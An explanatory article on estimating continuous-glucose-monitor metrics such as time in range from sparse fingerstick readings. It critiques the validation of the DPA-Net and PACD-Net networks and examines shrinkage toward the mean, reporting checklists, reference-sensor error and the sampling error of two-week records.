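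Noisy inputs are one cause. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024), written with astronomy in mind, traces the effect to the ratio between the true variation in an input and the error in measuring it. In the simplest case, where the input is the true value plus random noise, the slope is

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{true}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

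For time in range, 70 randomly timed fingersticks have a chance error of about 5.5 percentage points. If the true standard deviation is 15 points, $\lambda$ is 0.88. For time below range, $\lambda$ is much lower. If the chance error and the true standard deviation are both 2 points, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and a patient whose true value is 7% in a population averaging 3% has an expected estimate of 5%.

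Real models often shrink their estimates toward the mean too. In *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction*, Lee and Chen (2024) found this in all four standard methods they simulated. In *A Numerical Transform of Random Forest Regressors corrects Systematically-Biased Predictions* (2020), random forests trained on seven public datasets all gave estimates too close to the mean. Noise levels in one dataset ranged from 104 to 140 decibels, but the forest's estimates ranged only from 110 to 132.

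Lee and Chen call this bias, but *Predicting the global far-infrared SED of galaxies via machine learning techniques* (2019) calls it regression toward the mean and describes the model as unbiased. They disagree because they group the cases differently. The ideal model's estimates average 51% among patients whose *true* value is 45%, but the true values also average 51% among patients whose *estimate* is 51%. A doctor who sees one patient's estimate therefore has no reason to adjust it. A clinic that wants to find or count its sickest patients, however, has to account for how far estimates fall from a given true value on average.

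The choice of horizontal axis matters for the same reason. For the ideal model with an R² of 0.69, the errors show no slope when plotted against the estimate. They fall by 0.31 points for each one-point rise in time in range when plotted against the reference, and by 0.20 points when plotted against the average of the two. Bland and Altman warned against using either measurement alone as the axis, because the difference is mathematically related to each, but they were comparing instruments when neither gave the true value. When the reference is the accepted standard, plotting against it shows most directly how far the estimates are off for the sickest patients, although chance errors in the reference steepen the slope.

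### Rescaling and its price

An analyst can undo the shrinkage by stretching the estimates away from the average:

$$\hat{y}' = \mu + \frac{\hat{y} - \mu}{R^2}$$

The patient whose true value is 45% now has an expected estimate of 45%. But stretching the estimates also magnifies their random error. If the true values have a standard deviation of 15 points, RMSE rises from 8.4 points to 10.1, and R² falls from 0.69 to 0.55.

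Rescaling may be worthwhile for finding patients below 50%. If the errors follow a bell curve, a patient truly at 45% has a 43% chance of an estimate below 50% before rescaling and a 69% chance after it. However, the chance of wrongly placing a patient truly at 60% below 50% also rises, from 5% to 16%. Which error matters more depends on how the clinic uses the result.

Rescaling can also produce impossible values. An original estimate of 90% becomes 101%, and rescaling the three shares by different factors can make their sum differ from 100%. The right factor may also vary across the range. In the random forest study, a linear correction left curved patterns in the errors. Lee and Chen cite the criticism that such corrections rest on assumptions about the data and can make the estimates worse when those assumptions fail.

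One method corrects for shrinkage toward the mean during training. It requires the model's average prediction to match the true average among cases above the overall mean, and again among cases below it. In one simulation, this reduced the average overestimate in the lowest quarter of cases from 0.39 to 0.10 on the scale of the simulated outcome, but raised RMSE on new data from 0.54 to 0.64. Ranking models by RMSE alone will therefore favor those whose predictions shrink toward the mean.

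### What a full report contains

A validation report should give the bias and limits of agreement at several levels of the metric, with patients grouped by their reference values. It should also show calibration, the average true value at each level of the estimate. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, recommend a smooth calibration curve over the whole range, since analysts can hide errors by choosing convenient groups. In their example, a model's predicted risks of death after a heart attack were accurate at low values but too high above 20%, and a plot of ten grouped points would have hidden the error. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* recommends that reports on continuous outcomes include at least R², the calibration curve with its average error and slope, and the variance of the errors. A model that pulls its estimates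 toward the average can pass the calibration checks perfectly while overestimating low values and underestimating high ones, so the report still needs errors grouped by reference value.

Subgroups need their own error figures too. If a model's estimates average 8 points too high for the oldest fifth of patients and 2 points too low for everyone else, its overall bias is zero.

Readers also need a trivial baseline, such as the group average, the share of fingersticks in range or a conversion from HbA1c. In the invented group, predicting the average for every patient gives an MAE of about 12 points and an RMSE of 15. Missing data can distort these comparisons. If researchers drop everyone who removed the sensor at night or rarely pricked a finger, the error figures describe only the more diligent patients.

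Two international reporting checklists partly cover these validation studies. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out 27 items for studies of clinical prediction models that use regression or machine learning. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) covers diagnostic tests that use AI, and its items mostly suit tests that sort patients into categories, such as positive and negative.

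| Content of a full report | TRIPOD+AI | STARD-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of agreement | Not named; authors list whatever measures they used | Not named |
| Errors by level of the metric | Calibration, as an example | Results cross-tabulated against the reference |
| Errors by subgroup | Yes, for key subgroups | Bias and fairness checks, if undertaken |
| Confidence intervals | Yes | Yes |
| Trivial baseline | No | No |
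| Missing data | Yes, with reasons for omitting any | Yes, for both the test and the reference |
| Choice of reference | Definition, method and rationale | Enough detail to replicate, with rationale |
| Separate training and test patients | In the glossary; the checklist covers how authors divided the data | Description and size of each dataset |

A study of time in range could satisfy every item in both checklists and still omit the limits of agreement and any comparison with a trivial baseline. Collins and colleagues state that their checklist covers reporting and does not prescribe how to evaluate a model. For more specific advice on the limits, Gerke (2020), in *Reporting Standards for a Bland–Altman Agreement Analysis*, found seven published proposals for what such an analysis should report. Bland and Altman say researchers should ideally decide how large a difference is acceptable before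 they collect the data, which is a clinical judgment and cannot be derived from an error formula.

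## Two neural networks tested against continuous glucose monitors

Two neural networks from the University of Virginia roughly halve the average error of estimating time in range by counting the fingersticks in range. The error from counting was 9.7 percentage points in REPLACE-BG. Lei, Lobo and Xie published DPA-Net in October 2025, and Lei and colleagues followed it with PACD-Net in May 2026. Both networks estimate time in, above and below range from two weeks of fingersticks. The gain over counting is probably real, but DPA-Net's headline figure is better than its average result, and both papers test on volunteers from a single trial.

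### How DPA-Net works

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are.

DPA-Net's input is a grid with 14 rows, one per day, and 288 columns, one per five-minute slot. A patient who tests five times a day fills 70 of the 4,032 cells. A second grid of the same size, the mask, records which cells are empty, so that the network doesn't treat a missing reading as a glucose of zero. All the 8 a.m. readings fall in one column, so daily habits appear as vertical patterns.

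The data then follow two paths. The first tries to reconstruct the curve that a sensor would have recorded by filling in the whole grid. It uses attention, a calculation that sets how strongly each cell influences every other cell, so a reading from Tuesday morning can affect the value filled in for Thursday morning. The 4,032 cells form about 16 million such pairs. The shares of reconstructed values $\hat{g}_{d,t}$ in each range give one set of estimates, $p_j^{\text{curve}}$, where $j$ stands for in, above or below range.

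The second path skips the curve. Its filters pick up patterns on several time scales and produce three numbers, $\eta_j$, which a function called softmax converts into shares:

$$p_j^{\text{direct}} = \frac{e^{\eta_j}}{\sum_k e^{\eta_k}}$$

These are always positive and always sum to 1, so this path can't put a patient at 60% in range and 50% above it.

The loss has three terms. If $g_{d,t}$ is the CGM reading and $p_j$ the share calculated from the CGM, they are

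$$L_{\text{curve}} = \frac{1}{4032}\sum_{d,t}(g_{d,t}-\hat{g}_{d,t})^2$$

$$L_{\text{direct}} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_j (p_j - p_j^{\text{direct}})^2$$

$$L_{\text{agree}} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_j (p_j^{\text{curve}} - p_j^{\text{direct}})^2$$

Training minimizes a weighted sum of the three terms. The last term penalizes disagreement between the two paths, and Lei, Lobo and Xie credit it with improving both. As published, though, it can pull the direct estimates toward the curve but can't adjust the curve itself. Training adjusts the model according to the effect of tiny changes, and a tiny change in the curve doesn't alter the count of readings in range unless a reading sits right at a limit. For the term to adjust the curve, a smooth approximation would have to replace the count.

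Lei, Lobo and Xie also tested each path alone. The direct path had an average error of 10.6 points for time in range, slightly worse than counting. The curve path was off by 39 points. They blame the sparse input, which covers less than 2% of the slots, and the small number of patients. Shrinkage may contribute too, because a path that minimizes squared error tends to predict an average value where there is no nearby reading. In *Explainable cluster-based learning for prediction of postprandial glycemic events*, which reused data from 179 REPLACE-BG participants, a typical participant's average glucose was 156 mg/dL. A flat curve at that level gives a time in range of 100%, which is 37 points too high for someone whose true value is 63%.

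Together, the two paths had an average error of 4.7 points. This is a surprisingly large improvement given that each path alone does worse than counting, and the paper gives only one result for each version.

### Making fingersticks out of sensor records

Most of the studies in the public repository that supplied the training data recorded CGM readings but no fingersticks. Lei, Lobo and Xie made artificial fingersticks by keeping a few sensor readings from each day and blanking out the rest. They calculated the true shares from the full record. A single fortnight of readings can supply many training examples this way, each with a known correct answer.

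Randomly thinning sensor data to simulate fingersticks produces records unlike any real patient's. A quarter of the simulated readings fall between midnight and 6 a.m., compared with 9% in the Hungarian meter records. The simulated readings also have no timing error, so a network trained on them does not learn to correct for it. Each one exactly equals the sensor's value, whereas real meter readings often differ from it.

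To make the timing more realistic, Lei, Lobo and Xie trained a separate network, the active point selector. It scores each time slot in a day of CGM readings from 0 to 1 for how likely a patient is to test then, and keeps the five highest-scoring slots that are at least an hour apart. They trained it on REPLACE-BG, the only one of the datasets with both kinds of measurement. It often selects times when glucose is falling, as the participants did.

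The imitation is rough because the one-hour gap rules out the quick retests that follow a low glucose reading, and every artificial day has exactly five readings. The selector also learned the habits of people who could see their sensor readings.

The number of readings matters as well as their timing. Lei, Lobo and Xie trained DPA-Net on records thinned at random to seven densities and tested each version on real fingerstick readings. They report RMSE as a fraction, averaged over the three shares.

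| Readings kept per day in training | Share of CGM readings | Overall RMSE | MAE, time in range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | 30% | 0.188 | 20.8 |
| 58 | 20% | 0.076 | 6.7 |
| 29 | 10% | 0.076 | 6.6 |
| 14 | 5% | 0.062 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 2.8% | 0.061 | 5.7 |
| 7 | 2.5% | 0.081 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 2.1% | 0.082 | 7.5 |

Real patients in the test data supplied 1% to 4% of the readings a CGM would have, or roughly 3 to 12 a day. On their records, the network trained on 86 readings a day was off by more than 20 points, twice the error of counting. Training on more readings made the estimates far worse because the training grids no longer resembled the ones the network would receive in use.

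The differences at the bottom of the table are less convincing. Lei, Lobo and Xie attribute the jump in RMSE between eight and seven readings a day to instability in very sparse data. But in the 2026 paper, RMSE had a standard deviation of 0.011 across DPA-Net training runs with different random starting weights. With that much noise, two runs of an identical model would differ by 0.02 or more about one time in five.

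The test patients averaged 2.5%, or about seven readings a day, which is more than either group averaged in REPLACE-BG. The two-week test periods therefore seem to come from people who checked their glucose unusually often. Neither paper breaks down its errors by number of readings, so a clinic whose patients check twice a day can't tell from the published figures how well either network would work for them.

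### How PACD-Net learns from denser records

One CGM record can yield thousands of different sets of fingerstick readings. Some sets will include several low readings and others none, although the true share of time in each glucose range is the same for all of them. Lei and colleagues argue that a network trained on one set at a time fits that set's chance features, so they designed PACD-Net to give similar estimates for all sets from the same record.

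A generator makes six thinned copies of the CGM record for each two-week period in the training data. Two are dense, with half of all readings (144 a day), and four are sparse, with 3% (eight or nine a day). The dense copies keep readings from random times. The sparse copies keep readings either from random times or from times chosen by DPA-Net's selector with some randomness added. Each copy comes with a mask and a third grid that encodes the day and time of every cell.

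A "student" network receives the sparse copies, and a "teacher" network with the same structure receives the dense ones. Each compresses its input into a list of numbers that summarizes the fortnight. The student's summary also passes through a final layer that estimates the three shares. Training adjusts only the student's weights. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's, which gives the student a steady target.

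The student's loss again has three terms:

- The first is the squared difference between its estimated shares and the CGM's.
- A distillation term penalizes the student when its summary of a sparse copy differs from the teacher's summary of a dense copy of the same fortnight.
- A contrastive term compares the sparse copies with one another. It is low when copies of one fortnight have similar summaries and copies of different fortnights don't.

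For a single sparse copy, the contrastive term is

$$-\log\frac{\sum_{\text{same fortnight}} e^{\,\text{sim}/\tau}}{\sum_{\text{all other copies}} e^{\,\text{sim}/\tau}}$$

where sim is the similarity between that copy's summary and another's, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the term separates close matches from distant ones. Once training is over, the teacher has no further role. The student takes a patient's real fingersticks and estimates the shares.

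This design can make estimates steadier, but it can't restore missing information. If a patient has lows but none appear in their 70 readings, the readings look the same as those of someone who has no lows. The best estimate for both is therefore an average, consistent with the argument about shrinkage.

PACD-Net also replaces DPA-Net's two paths with a Swin Transformer, which applies attention within small windows of the grid and then shifts the windows so that information spreads between them. Lei and colleagues built the model in stages to measure what each part contributed. A plain convolutional network had an overall RMSE of 0.084. The Swin Transformer lowered it to 0.068, distillation to 0.061 and the contrastive term to 0.053. Over the same stages, the average error for time in range fell from 8.1 points to 4.7.

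The full network estimated time below range only slightly better than the plain one, with an average error of 1.6 percentage points compared with 1.7. The loss function may explain this, because it squares errors in percentage points and gives the three shares equal weight. With average errors of 1.6, 4.7 and 5.0 points, time below range contributes only about 5% of the total loss, so estimating it better would reduce the loss very little.

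### Results on real fingersticks

Both papers tested their networks on real fingersticks from REPLACE-BG participants, with the CGM as the reference. The ± figures are standard deviations over repeated training runs.

| Method | Overall RMSE | MAE, time in range | MAE, time above range | MAE, time below range | Overall R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting fingersticks | 0.099 | 9.7 | 9.3 | 2.2 | 0.864 |
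| DPA-Net, 2025 | 0.050 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 0.691 |
| DPA-Net, repeated in 2026 | 0.061 ± 0.011 | 5.9 ± 1.2 | 5.8 ± 1.0 | 1.8 ± 0.6 | 0.615 ± 0.074 |
| PACD-Net, 2026 | 0.053 ± 0.003 | 4.7 ± 0.3 | 5.0 ± 0.4 | 1.6 ± 0.2 | 0.677 ± 0.025 |

An average error near 5 points for time in range is good for this amount of data. In a group like REPLACE-BG, a method that used only the number of readings in range, had 70 randomly timed readings per patient, and shrank its estimates by the ideal amount would still have an average error of about 4.2 points. The networks also use the glucose values themselves, which carry more information than a count, but timing error and disagreement between meter and sensor reduce their accuracy. A better network probably couldn't reduce the error much further without more readings.

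The overall RMSE makes the results look slightly better than they are because it averages three shares, and one of them, time below range, is so small that its errors are small too. The errors in time in range and time above range are nearly equal and opposite, since a patient with few lows spends almost all her time in one or the other. An overall RMSE of 0.053 therefore implies an RMSE of nearly 7 percentage points for time in range. If PACD-Net's estimates have no overall bias, the limits of agreement would be about ±13 points. When it estimates a patient's time in range at 70%, the true figure could easily be 60% or 80%.

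The networks may add very little when estimating time spent with low glucose. *Explainable cluster-based learning for prediction of postprandial glycemic events* describes 179 participants who spent a median of 2.1% of the time between 54 and 70 mg/dL, with half of them between 1.4% and 3.5%. The median share of time below 54 was another 0.5%. By these figures, assigning everyone the typical value, without using any fingersticks, would give an average error of roughly 2 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for PACD-Net.

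### Choosing settings on the test patients

DPA-Net's RMSE of 0.050 comes from a version trained on mixed records. The selector chose the readings on 40% of the days in each two-week period, and Lei, Lobo and Xie picked eight at random on the other days. They tried nine such mixtures as well as the seven random densities, and tested all 16 on the test fingersticks.

| Share of days using the selector | Overall RMSE |
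|---|---|
| 20% | 0.069 |
| 30% | 0.072 |
| 35% | 0.072 |
| **40%** | **0.050** |
| 45% | 0.065 |
| 50% | 0.070 |
| 60% | 0.064 |
| 70% | 0.063 |
| 80% | 0.072 |

Lei, Lobo and Xie conclude that a moderate amount of realistic timing helps and that too much makes the network rigid. That would produce a gradual dip in the error, but the table shows a single low value between two ordinary ones. Going from 35% to 40% changes how the readings are chosen for 0.7 days in every 14. It is hard to see why this would cut RMSE by 30%, or why another 0.7 days would undo most of the gain.

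Luck is a simpler explanation for the 0.050 result. If all nine mixtures were equally good and their results varied as much as the repeated runs did, around 0.061 with a standard deviation of 0.011, the lowest of the nine would average about 0.045, so 0.050 is unremarkable. Choosing the lowest of many noisy results biases the reported figure downward. The repeated runs give a fairer estimate for DPA-Net, 0.061, which is also what it scored with eight random readings a day and no selector.

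Researchers usually guard against this by comparing settings on a third group of patients, preferably with several runs of each setting. They then use the test patients once, to evaluate the final model.

A related problem is that the selector was probably trained on data from some or all of the test patients. Lei, Lobo and Xie used REPLACE-BG both to train the selector and to test DPA-Net, and they do not describe splitting the participants between the two uses. The leak is narrow, because the selector carries information about when people test, not about their time in range. It could still make the training records match the habits of the test patients. The version trained on eight random readings a day avoids this problem.

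Lei and colleagues trained PACD-Net on some REPLACE-BG participants and tested it on others, but they chose its settings using the same patients whose results they report. They compared ten combinations, varying the density of the dense copies and the number of each kind, and kept the best. RMSE ranged from 0.053 to 0.061. Repeated runs of PACD-Net also averaged 0.053, so that figure doesn't depend on one lucky run, but the chosen settings may still suit these patients better than others. Even the worst of the ten had a much lower error than counting, so this casts more doubt on the exact figure than on the improvement. Lei and colleagues also don't mention retraining the selector, which may have learned from the patients they later tested on.

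PACD-Net's lead over DPA-Net is less certain. The gap is 0.008, and the paper doesn't give the number of runs. With five runs of each network, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.005, too large to rule out chance. That estimate covers only the randomness of training, and a different set of test patients could also change the gap. The training data may have differed too. DPA-Net was trained in 2025 on other studies in the repository, while PACD-Net's training data include part of REPLACE-BG, and Lei and colleagues don't say whether they retrained DPA-Net on the same mixture. PACD-Net's smaller variation between runs may be the more useful result, because a clinic would use a single trained network rather than an average of several.

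All five figures in the row for counting match those in the 2025 paper to three decimals. Counting involves no randomness, so either the two papers used the same test fortnights or the later one copied the row. If it copied the row, PACD-Net and counting may have been tested on different patients.

### The R² puzzle

In the results table of the 2026 paper by Lei and colleagues, counting has the largest errors of any method and also the highest R², at 0.864. They write in the text that PACD-Net has the highest R², but the table lists its R² as 0.677.

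Both papers define R² by the squared-error formula, calculate it for each share and average the three. Counting can't reach 0.864 by that formula if the test patients resembled the rest of the trial. An RMSE is never smaller than the MAE, so counting's RMSE for time in range was at least 9.7 points. With the trial's standard deviation of 13 points, its R² for time in range could be at most

$$1 - \left(\frac{9.7}{13}\right)^2 = 0.44$$

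Even with a perfect 1 for each of the other two shares, the average would be only 0.81.

Perhaps the test fortnights varied more than the trial as a whole. To see how much more they would have to vary, let $r_j$ be counting's RMSE for share $j$ and $v_j$ the variance of the reference. The published averages imply that the three values of $r_j$ sum to 0.298 and the three values of $r_j^2/v_j$ sum to 0.409. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

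$$\sum_j v_j \;\ge\; \frac{\left(\sum_j r_j\right)^2}{\sum_j r_j^2/v_j} = \frac{0.298^2}{0.409} \approx 0.217$$

Time below range varies by only a few points and adds almost nothing to this total, so time in range and time above range would need standard deviations of about 33 points. Among the 179 participants mentioned earlier, the middle half had a time in range between 55.7% and 69.9%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11 points. DPA-Net's 2025 figures pass the same test because they require a standard deviation of about 11 points.

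The 0.864 is therefore probably some other quantity. It could be a squared correlation, which can be high even when a method's estimates are consistently too low. But 0.864 would be a high squared correlation here, because with 70 readings per patient, chance error alone would limit it to about 0.84 for time in range in a group like this one, and to a lower value for time below range.

Pooling fits the published R² better than a squared correlation does. It would mean putting all the values for the three shares into one list and calculating a single R². Time in range averages about 63%, time above range 34% and time below range 3%, so the list would vary a great deal even if every patient were identical. Its standard deviation would be about 27 points, and an RMSE of 9.9 points would then give an R² of 0.86, almost exactly the published value. Neither paper confirms either explanation, and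 both are inferred from the published averages.

On the pooled scale, DPA-Net's 2025 result would be about 0.97. DPA-Net beats counting whenever both are scored with the same formula, so the 0.864 isn't evidence that counting is better.

### What the papers leave out and what followed

Neither paper reports limits of agreement or gives the bias as a number. Both assess bias visually with scatter plots, in which counting tends to underestimate time in range and the full networks' estimates lie closer to the diagonal. Neither reports errors separately for patients with poor glucose control, whose estimates shrinkage should distort most, or for the two trial arms, which had different testing instructions. The papers also don't state how many patients and fortnights were in the test set, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval.

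The only simple baseline is counting, although a comparison with HbA1c would have been easy because the trial measured it three times. A doctor deciding whether to adopt PACD-Net would want to know how much it adds to the HbA1c test the patient already has, and whether a simpler model combining HbA1c with the fingersticks would do as well.

Both tests also lack an outside cohort with real fingersticks. DPA-Net comes closer because the network that estimates the shares trained on other studies, and only the selector learned from REPLACE-BG. PACD-Net's training data include part of the trial, so some of its training patients met the same entry criteria and wore the same sensor as the test patients. Researchers could run a partial check on sensor records alone. *Narrowing the A1c gap* uses four years of CGM data from 736 people with type 1 diabetes in Granada, Spain, mostly from a different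 brand of sensor, the FreeStyle Libre 2. Thinning those records would test the networks on new patients, though without real meters or testing habits.

Nobody appears to have published a reply to either network, and the most closely related recent work addresses other tasks. *GlucoFM* (2026) presents a general-purpose model with a similar grid and mask, but its input is CGM data and the empty cells are gaps in the sensor record. *Peak-Nadir Encoding for Efficient CGM Data Compression and High-Fidelity Reconstruction* (2026) recalculates CGM metrics from a few points per day. Its algorithm selects the most informative points, such as peaks and troughs, from the complete curve, which a patient with only a meter doesn't have.

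Lei, Lobo and Xie describe DPA-Net as the first of its kind. The most similar work is older and comes from the same university, where researchers used machine learning to build the virtual CGM traces for all 1,440 participants in the DCCT, according to UVA School of Medicine's *CDT PhD Candidate Receives Gold Student Research Award* (2025). The DCCT predates CGMs, so nobody can check the time in range from those traces against a sensor.

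The tests also lack a comparison with a second sensor, which could change the results for low glucose. *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) describes 45 people who wore a Libre and a Dexcom at the same time. Seventeen of them spent more than 4% of the time below range according to the Libre, but none did according to the Dexcom.

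## Errors in the reference device itself

A validation study scores an estimate against a sensor's readings, so the sensor's errors affect the score. Three things are easy to confuse: the true value, the reference reading and the agreed standard. The true value is the share of time that a patient's blood glucose was in range, while the reference reading is the share that one particular sensor recorded. Under the agreed standard, a reading from any brand of sensor counts as time in range, and the target is above 70%. If blood glucose was in range for 68% of a two-week period, two sensors worn side by side might record 66% and 75%. The standard accepts both readings, although the first misses the target and the second meets it.

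### Independent and shared errors

Let $T_i$ be the true value for patient $i$. The sensor reads $y_i = T_i + u_i$ and the model estimates $\hat{y}_i = T_i + v_i$, so the error that a validation study records is $\hat{y}_i - y_i = v_i - u_i$. If the two errors have standard deviations $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_v$ and a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$\text{Var}(\hat{y} - y) = \sigma_v^2 + \sigma_u^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_u\sigma_v$$

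When the errors are independent, $\rho$ is zero and the variances add. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points and the sensor's have a standard deviation of 5, the model's errors will appear to have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{36+25}$, or 7.8 points. If true time in range has a standard deviation of 13 points, the sensor's readings have a variance of 169 + 25, and even a model that was exactly right for every patient would have an R² of only 0.87.

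When the errors are positively correlated, part of the model's error cancels in the subtraction. With $\rho$ at 0.6, the same model appears to have errors of 5.0 points instead of its true 6. The apparent error is smaller than the true error whenever $\rho$ exceeds $\sigma_u/2\sigma_v$, or 0.42 in this example. Shared bias also cancels. If the model and the sensor both read 4 points too low, the measured bias will be zero.

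Researchers can measure the independent part of the sensor's error by having some patients wear two identical sensors at the same time. If the differences between the paired time-in-range readings have a standard deviation of 7.1 percentage points, each sensor's independent error has a standard deviation of 7.1/√2, or about 5 points. Subtracting 5² from the variance of the differences between the model's estimates and the sensor's readings then gives the variance of the model's own error. This method can't detect errors that both sensors share.

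### Fingersticks on both sides of the comparison

In REPLACE-BG, the networks' input and the reference shared errors because participants calibrated their sensors with their own fingersticks. All participants also used the same model of meter. The two required calibrations a day amounted to about 70% of the CGM-only group's fingersticks and about 37% of the comparison group's.

A meter that reads high therefore raises both the fingersticks and the sensor trace. Suppose a patient's glucose averages 160 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 37% of that average, close to the typical figures in the trial, and the logarithm of her glucose is normally distributed. Her true time in range is 68%. If her meter reads 5% too high and the sensor follows it, both will show about 63%. A model that matched the sensor's figure exactly would be more than four percentage points too low, but the study would record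 no error.

The shared fingersticks made the networks look more accurate by an unknown amount. The sensor makes errors of its own between calibrations. The simple method of counting fingersticks also benefited, so the networks' advantage over counting is more reliable than their absolute error of about 5 points. Testing against a factory-calibrated sensor would avoid the shared fingersticks.

Using separate sensors for training and testing would not remove every shared error. Training rewards a network for matching the sensor, including any consistent tendency to read high or low. If all the training and test sensors read 5% low, the network will learn to do the same, and its measured bias will be close to zero.

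### How far sensors depart from blood

CGM accuracy is usually reported as the mean absolute relative difference (MARD), the average gap between sensor and blood readings as a percentage of the blood reading. *Toward standardized continuous glucose monitoring validation* lists about 8.2% for the Dexcom G7 and 7.8% for the FreeStyle Libre 3, both against a laboratory analyzer. It lists 17.2% for the Sinocare iCan i3, based on 36 people who compared the sensor with an ordinary meter at home. An earlier single-center study of the i3 found 9.4% on the abdomen and 9.8% on the arm. The same product can therefore appear nearly twice as accurate in one study as in another, partly because the comparison readings also contain errors.

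MARD also ignores the direction of errors, which greatly affects time in range. If the same patient, whose true time in range is 68%, wears two sensors that each have a MARD of 8%, they can record quite different results. If the first sensor's errors are randomly high or low, they mostly cancel over a fortnight, and her recorded time in range falls by about one percentage point. If the second sensor always reads 8% low, her recorded time in range rises by about six points, to 74%, because many readings that should be above 180 mg/dL fall below it.

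Consistent differences of this size have a physical cause. Blood from a fingertip (capillary blood) contains more glucose than blood from a vein, because tissues absorb some of the glucose before the blood reaches the vein. *International clinical opinion on transparency, standardisation, and calibration alignment* (Pemberton, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) puts the average gap at around 10% in people with type 1 diabetes, with a range from about 5% at rest to about 30% while glucose rises quickly after a meal. When glucose falls quickly, blood from a vein can contain more glucose than blood from a fingertip.

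A sensor measures glucose in the interstitial fluid, and its software converts the signal into an estimate of blood glucose. Manufacturers develop and test that software against different kinds of blood sample. Abbott compared the Libre 2 and 3 with venous blood, and Roche compared its SmartGuide with capillary blood. Dexcom compared the G6 and G7 with venous blood from a warmed arm or hand, which is closer to arterial blood. For the invented patient, a sensor that matched venous blood would read 10% below one that matched capillary blood. Her time in range would rise from 68% to about 75%, and her time below range would rise from 1.7% to 3.3%.

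### Several sensors on one person

Head-to-head studies find differences about this large. In a trial by Guido Freckmann's group, adults with type 1 diabetes wore three current sensors at once for 14 days (*Gleicher Mensch, unterschiedliche Glukose-Werte*, press release from the German Diabetes Society (DDG), 2026). Whether a person met a treatment target could depend on the sensor, above all for low glucose. According to Pemberton and colleagues, three widely used systems can differ by up to 10 percentage points in the same person's time in range. When glucose was normal or high, one of the three read mostly below even the venous level, but when it was low, all three read between the venous and capillary levels.

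Older sensors also disagreed about low glucose. *The Need for Standardization of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Performance Evaluation* (Pleus, Eichenlaub and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison of the Dexcom G5 with the FreeStyle Libre in which 11 of 24 people spent more than 4% of the time below range according to one sensor and less than 4% according to the other. A doctor following the 4% guideline limit would have treated almost half of them differently depending on the brand.

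Average glucose also differs between sensors. In *CGMacros*, a dataset on diet and glucose from people who wore two sensors, healthy adults averaged 85 mg/dL on an Abbott FreeStyle and 122 on a Dexcom G6. People with type 2 diabetes averaged 138 and 166, respectively. Pooling data from several brands therefore trains a model on different target values for similar patients, and a model without the brand as an input can only learn a compromise between them.

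### Giving manufacturers one target

Pleus and colleagues write for a working group of the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC), which wants every manufacturer to test against the same kind of blood measurement. They expect sensors designed to match the same measurement to give similar readings. They cite HbA1c as a precedent. Laboratories' HbA1c results once differed too much for shared treatment targets, and a standardization program brought them into agreement.

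Members of the group published detailed advice in *Recommendations on the Collection of Comparator Measurement Data* (Freckmann, Pleus and colleagues, 2025). Under the IFCC framework, as Pemberton and colleagues describe it, a study should enroll at least 100 adults, at least 80% of them with type 1 diabetes, and take capillary samples every 15 minutes. The laboratory method's bias may not exceed 2.1%. Participants eat a meal to raise their glucose quickly and then take insulin to bring it down, because slow changes can hide a sensor's errors. The researchers group the errors by the blood value, so that when a sensor misses a low, the error isn't counted in the normal range.

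Pemberton and colleagues are less optimistic about the result than Pleus and colleagues. Two sensors can both pass and still differ consistently, because the rules limit error but let each manufacturer choose its own algorithm. Pemberton and colleagues want manufacturers to state how their sensors' readings compare with those from capillary and venous blood.

Setting a separate target for each sensor would be quicker, but Pleus and colleagues reject this because each new generation of sensors would need new targets and health records would be harder to compare. The DDG also prefers standardization. The practical obstacle is smaller for a validation study, because researchers can name the sensor and report results separately for each brand.

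### Fourteen days as a sample

A complete two-week record gives the patient's time in range, as measured by the sensor, for those two weeks. Doctors usually want to know how well the patient's treatment is working in general, and for that purpose the two weeks are a sample.

The formula that Camerlingo and colleagues derived for correlated readings also gives the sampling error of a complete sensor record. For time below range in long records, it is close to

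$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\alpha}{1-\alpha}}$$

where $p$ is the patient's usual time below range, $n$ is the number of readings, and $\alpha$ is again the correlation between neighboring readings. Here they used 0.917 for $\alpha$ instead of the median, because the people with the most persistent lows dominate the error in long records. The second fraction is then 23.1, so a fortnight of sensor data is worth about 175 independent readings. That is only two and a half times as many as a patient collects with five well-spaced fingersticks a day.

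For a patient who usually spends 3% of the time below range, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points. She would exceed the 4% limit in roughly one in five two-week periods with no change in her treatment or habits. The formula assumes that her underlying risk stays constant, but its predictions closely matched the errors in real REPLACE-BG records for windows of up to 30 days.

Zoet, Urgert and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of the relation between continuous glucose monitoring observation period and the estimation error*, studied the same problem without a formula. They used long sensor records from 200 Dutch patients, 87% of them with type 1 diabetes. For each patient they compared every window of 1 to 89 days with the 90 days ending on the same date, and averaged the absolute differences.

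| Days recorded | Time in range: average error against 90 days (points) | Time below range: standard error at a usual value of 4.3% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 | 5.6 |
| 7 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| 14 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| 28 | 3.4 | 1.1 |

The middle column comes from Zoet and colleagues, and the last from Camerlingo and colleagues' full formula. With 14 days of data, 65% of the Dutch patients had an average time-in-range error under 5 points. It took 29 days for 90% of patients to reach that level. For time below range, it took 51 days for 90% of patients to have an average error under 1 point, and the limit for time below range in older people is itself only 1%.

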